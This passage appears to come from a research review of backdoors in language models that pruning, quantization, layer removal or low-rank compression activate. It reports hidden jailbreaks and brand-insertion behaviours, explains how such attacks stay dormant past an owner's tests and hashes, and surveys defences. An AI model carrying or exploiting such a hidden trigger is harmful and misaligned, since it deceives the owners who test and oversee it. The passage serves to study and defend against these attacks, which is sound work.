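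Calibrating with harmful requests and suitable refusals worked much better, but only for SparseGPT. In the three models tested, it reduced jailbreak success from 36–89% to below 4% and lowered benchmark scores by 3.6 points. With Wanda, jailbreak success stayed between 87% and 93%. SparseGPT uses the calibration data to correct the surviving weights, which may explain the difference.

Restoring the suppressing weights after pruning reduced jailbreak success to 14% or less, but a real user doesn't know which weights these are. The researchers also tried restoring the 5% of weights with the lowest scores in the attacked model. Jailbreak success with Wanda pruning remained between 36% and 75%, because training the suppressing weights had raised their scores and many were no longer in the lowest 5%.

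Retraining the pruned Qwen model on general instructions improved its benchmark scores but didn't remove the jailbreak. When half of the training data consisted of refusals, the jailbreak's success rate fell almost to zero within five training steps. This repair is quick, but the owner has to know what is wrong, because refusals would be the wrong training data for a model that already refuses everything. *ReQOR* (2026) addresses this problem for attacks activated by quantization by trying to repair the internal changes that quantization causes on harmless prompts, without using examples of the malicious behaviour.

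### Follow-up studies in 2026

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the 2025 attack. The closest independent evidence is in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026). Evans and Tanner trained their own pruning-activated backdoor into Phi-2, a small language model. The backdoor added a chosen word to answers when the question contained a trigger. Pruning 20% of the weights raised its success rate from 32% to 99.3%.

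Their attack was easier to notice than the 2025 version because it already worked on about a third of triggered questions before pruning, and because pruning reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 64.5%. A model with a conventional backdoor lost only 2.5 points under the same pruning. The result confirms that pruning can activate a backdoor in a language model, but not that an attacker can always hide the backdoor well.

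Low-rank compression can also activate a backdoor. Evans and Tanner reduced the rank of the last layer from 10 to 8 in three ten-class image classifiers. The share of triggered pictures that the networks assigned to the attacker's class rose from about 10% to between 96% and 98%, and accuracy on other pictures hardly changed.

They also prove a limit on how little pruning can activate a backdoor. Let $\gamma$ be the lead of the correct class over the runner-up for some input, $L$ the greatest rate at which the scores can change with the weights, and $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$ the combined size of the deleted weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). The answer can change only if

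$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert.$$

For one picture in a ResNet-18 network, the lead was 2.55. At 10% sparsity the right-hand side was 1.61, too small for the class to change. At 11% it was 5.40, large enough for a change, but the class didn't change until 17%. The calculation used an estimate of $L$, so its guarantee is less strict than the theorem's. In practice, an owner who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure the lead on a triggered input.

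*All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) comes from the same laboratory as the 2025 study. The researchers reran the earlier attack and reported 67% success when the model was pruned with Wanda to 20% sparsity. Quantization activated the attack only 8% of the time, so they developed a more general one. During training, they repeatedly simulated different changes to the model, such as random noise, varying levels of magnitude pruning and the loss of randomly chosen layers. The model learned to behave normally when unchanged and maliciously after a simulated change.

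Attack success exceeded 20% in 137 of the 156 tested combinations of four models, three hidden behaviours, and 13 ways of pruning, quantizing or merging. Two methods of removing three whole layers from Llama activated a hidden jailbreak in 80% and 95% of cases, so the problem isn't limited to unstructured pruning. But the same methods activated another hidden behaviour, mentioning a particular brand, only 5% of the time.

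Some changes that weren't part of the training also activated the attack. Three low-rank compression methods made Llama mention the brand in 96% to 99% of answers, while LLM-Pruner, another structured method, did so in 15%. The effect of harmless retraining varied with the data. Further training on Wikipedia text made the brand appear in 71% of answers within 100 steps, but training on programming tasks didn't activate the attack.

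Zhan and colleagues say benchmark scores wouldn't easily reveal the attacked models, which seems right for some of them. But the Llama model with the hidden jailbreak averaged 62.4 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.5 for the original. An owner who ran the same tests on the official model would have reason to be suspicious.

### Ordinary pruning can weaken refusals

Pruning can make a model less safe even without an attacker. Egashira and colleagues pruned the original versions of their five models for comparison. On average, the unpruned models complied with 12% of harmful requests. Pruning with Wanda left this figure unchanged at 20% sparsity but raised it to 19% at 50% sparsity and 31% with a 2:4 pattern. The models also became less capable, with the benchmark average falling from 66 to 53 and then to 35.

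Individual results varied widely around the averages. With the 2:4 pattern, Gemma's compliance rose from 0% to 6%, and Llama's from 7.3% to 29.3%. Magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity slightly reduced compliance in three of the models, but two of those three could no longer solve any problems on a mathematics benchmark. A very low compliance rate may therefore just mean that the model can no longer answer properly.

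Removing layers can do more damage. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that small language models from several families refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before this pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards. A pruned Qwen model retrained partly on safety examples behaved like the original again, refusing 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Another version, retrained without safety examples, refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

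*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) offers the explanation that pruning may delete specialised parts that recognise harmful prompts, because ordinary importance scores ignore safety. If so, choosing which weights to remove with safety in mind should help, and two studies suggest that it does. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), Llama-2-7B-Chat at a pruning ratio of 30% wrongly accepted 35% of prompts with an existing method and 22% with one designed to preserve refusals. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) selects weights whose removal makes a model safer, and removing them raised refusals on one set of prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%.

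Deliberately removing safety-related neurons can also weaken refusals, but *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) and *Mask2Shield* (2026) describe training intended to preserve refusals after such removal.

### Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

Someone with access to a model's weights can retrain it on harmful examples until it stops refusing. No one appears to have published an experiment that retrains an ordinary model and a pruned copy in this way and compares how quickly they stop refusing. The same comparison seems to be missing for models compressed to a lower rank.

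The closest result is in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which examines models pruned specifically to reduce harmful responses. The researchers retrained the pruned models on harmless instructions, which can accidentally weaken refusals, and scored the harmfulness of the models' answers from 0 to 1.

| Model | Unpruned, after retraining | Pruned, after retraining |
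|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.224 | 0.153 |

The pruned models were less harmful in every case, but the benefit was much smaller in the largest model. These figures provide little evidence about Wanda or SparseGPT, which aren't designed to find harmful mechanisms, or about an attacker who retrains on harmful examples.

It is hard to predict how an ordinary pruned model would compare. It may start with weaker refusals, which should make the attack easier. It has fewer weights to train if the deleted ones stay at zero, but an attacker who controls the training can let the deleted weights change too.

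### What the owner's checks can detect

An owner who tests only the published model leaves what *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) calls a "validation–deployment gap". The obvious remedy is to test the pruned model with the same sparsity, calibration data and later changes as the deployed model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes a similar check for quantization, which tests an adapter with both the original and compressed models, then compares the number of new errors with a tolerance the owner sets.

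Such a test would easily catch most of the attacks in the 2025 study if it included the right kind of prompt. A few ordinary questions would almost certainly expose a model that refuses 90% of them, but the owner would find a hidden jailbreak only by trying harmful requests. Rarer behaviours take more prompts to detect. If a brand name appears in 5% of answers, 20 randomly chosen prompts have a 36% chance of missing it, and 100 have less than a 1% chance.

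To tell whether a pruned model was attacked, the owner also needs to compare it with an unattacked model pruned the same way. After SparseGPT pruning with a 2:4 pattern, the attacked Llama model complied with 19.3% of harmful requests, and the unattacked one with 18.7%. Testing would show that both are unsafe to deploy, but not that somebody had tampered with one.

A hidden behaviour that also needs a trigger is much harder to find. One attack by Zhan and colleagues made a pruned model answer in Chinese when the prompt contained a particular three-word phrase. After magnitude pruning, Llama did this for 96% of prompts with the phrase and 1% of those without it. An owner who doesn't know the phrase would probably see nothing unusual before or after pruning.

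Keeping the pruning choice unpredictable might prevent an attack from activating, though it wouldn't detect one. The evidence for this is weak. The attacker in the 2025 study already had to work without knowing the method, the sparsity or the calibration data. Zhan and colleagues found that, in the layer they examined most closely, Wanda and SparseGPT each overlapped with magnitude pruning on more than 90% of the weights to delete. Keeping the choice between these methods secret therefore leaves little uncertainty about which weights will be deleted.

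Zhan and colleagues trained their attack for sparsities between 20% and 50%, and it failed at 10%. The brand name appeared in only 2% of answers at 10% sparsity, compared with 47% at 20% and 98% at 30%. The 2025 attack used at most the lowest-scoring 5% of weights for suppression, so 10% sparsity might well activate it.

Deleting weights at random would be less predictable, but it would also delete important ones. *ToxScreen* (2026) compares five pruning methods, including random deletion, on language models with conventional backdoors. None of the methods removed the backdoors without harming the model's abilities. At 50% sparsity, removing attention heads or feed-forward layers reduced one backdoor's success rate from 21% to 10% or 7%, respectively, but the models kept only about 75% of their score on a general knowledge test. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of answers persisted and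 sometimes grew stronger as the model deteriorated. These experiments didn't include backdoors activated by pruning, so it's still unclear whether random deletion would stop one.

Making the choice of what to prune unpredictable helps even less against an insider who arrives after the pruning, because the insider can read the remaining weights and choose a neuron to overwrite.

File hashes cover that case much better, because they detect even an edit that passes every behavioural test. But a hash can't show that the original file was safe. A user who downloads a model with a hidden behaviour that pruning activates gets exactly the file the attacker published, so the hash matches.

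Pruning also changes the model file, so the publisher's hash no longer matches it. The owner has to record a new hash, preferably of the exact file that passed the tests. If they prune again or merge in an adapter, they need to rerun the tests and record another hash.

A model's behaviour can change even when the deployed file's hash matches. To speed up models that process images, some software discards part of each image's internal representation, which leaves the weights unchanged. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor designed to stay inactive until the owner switches this feature on. Because the file is identical either way, the owner would have to run the tests with the feature on.
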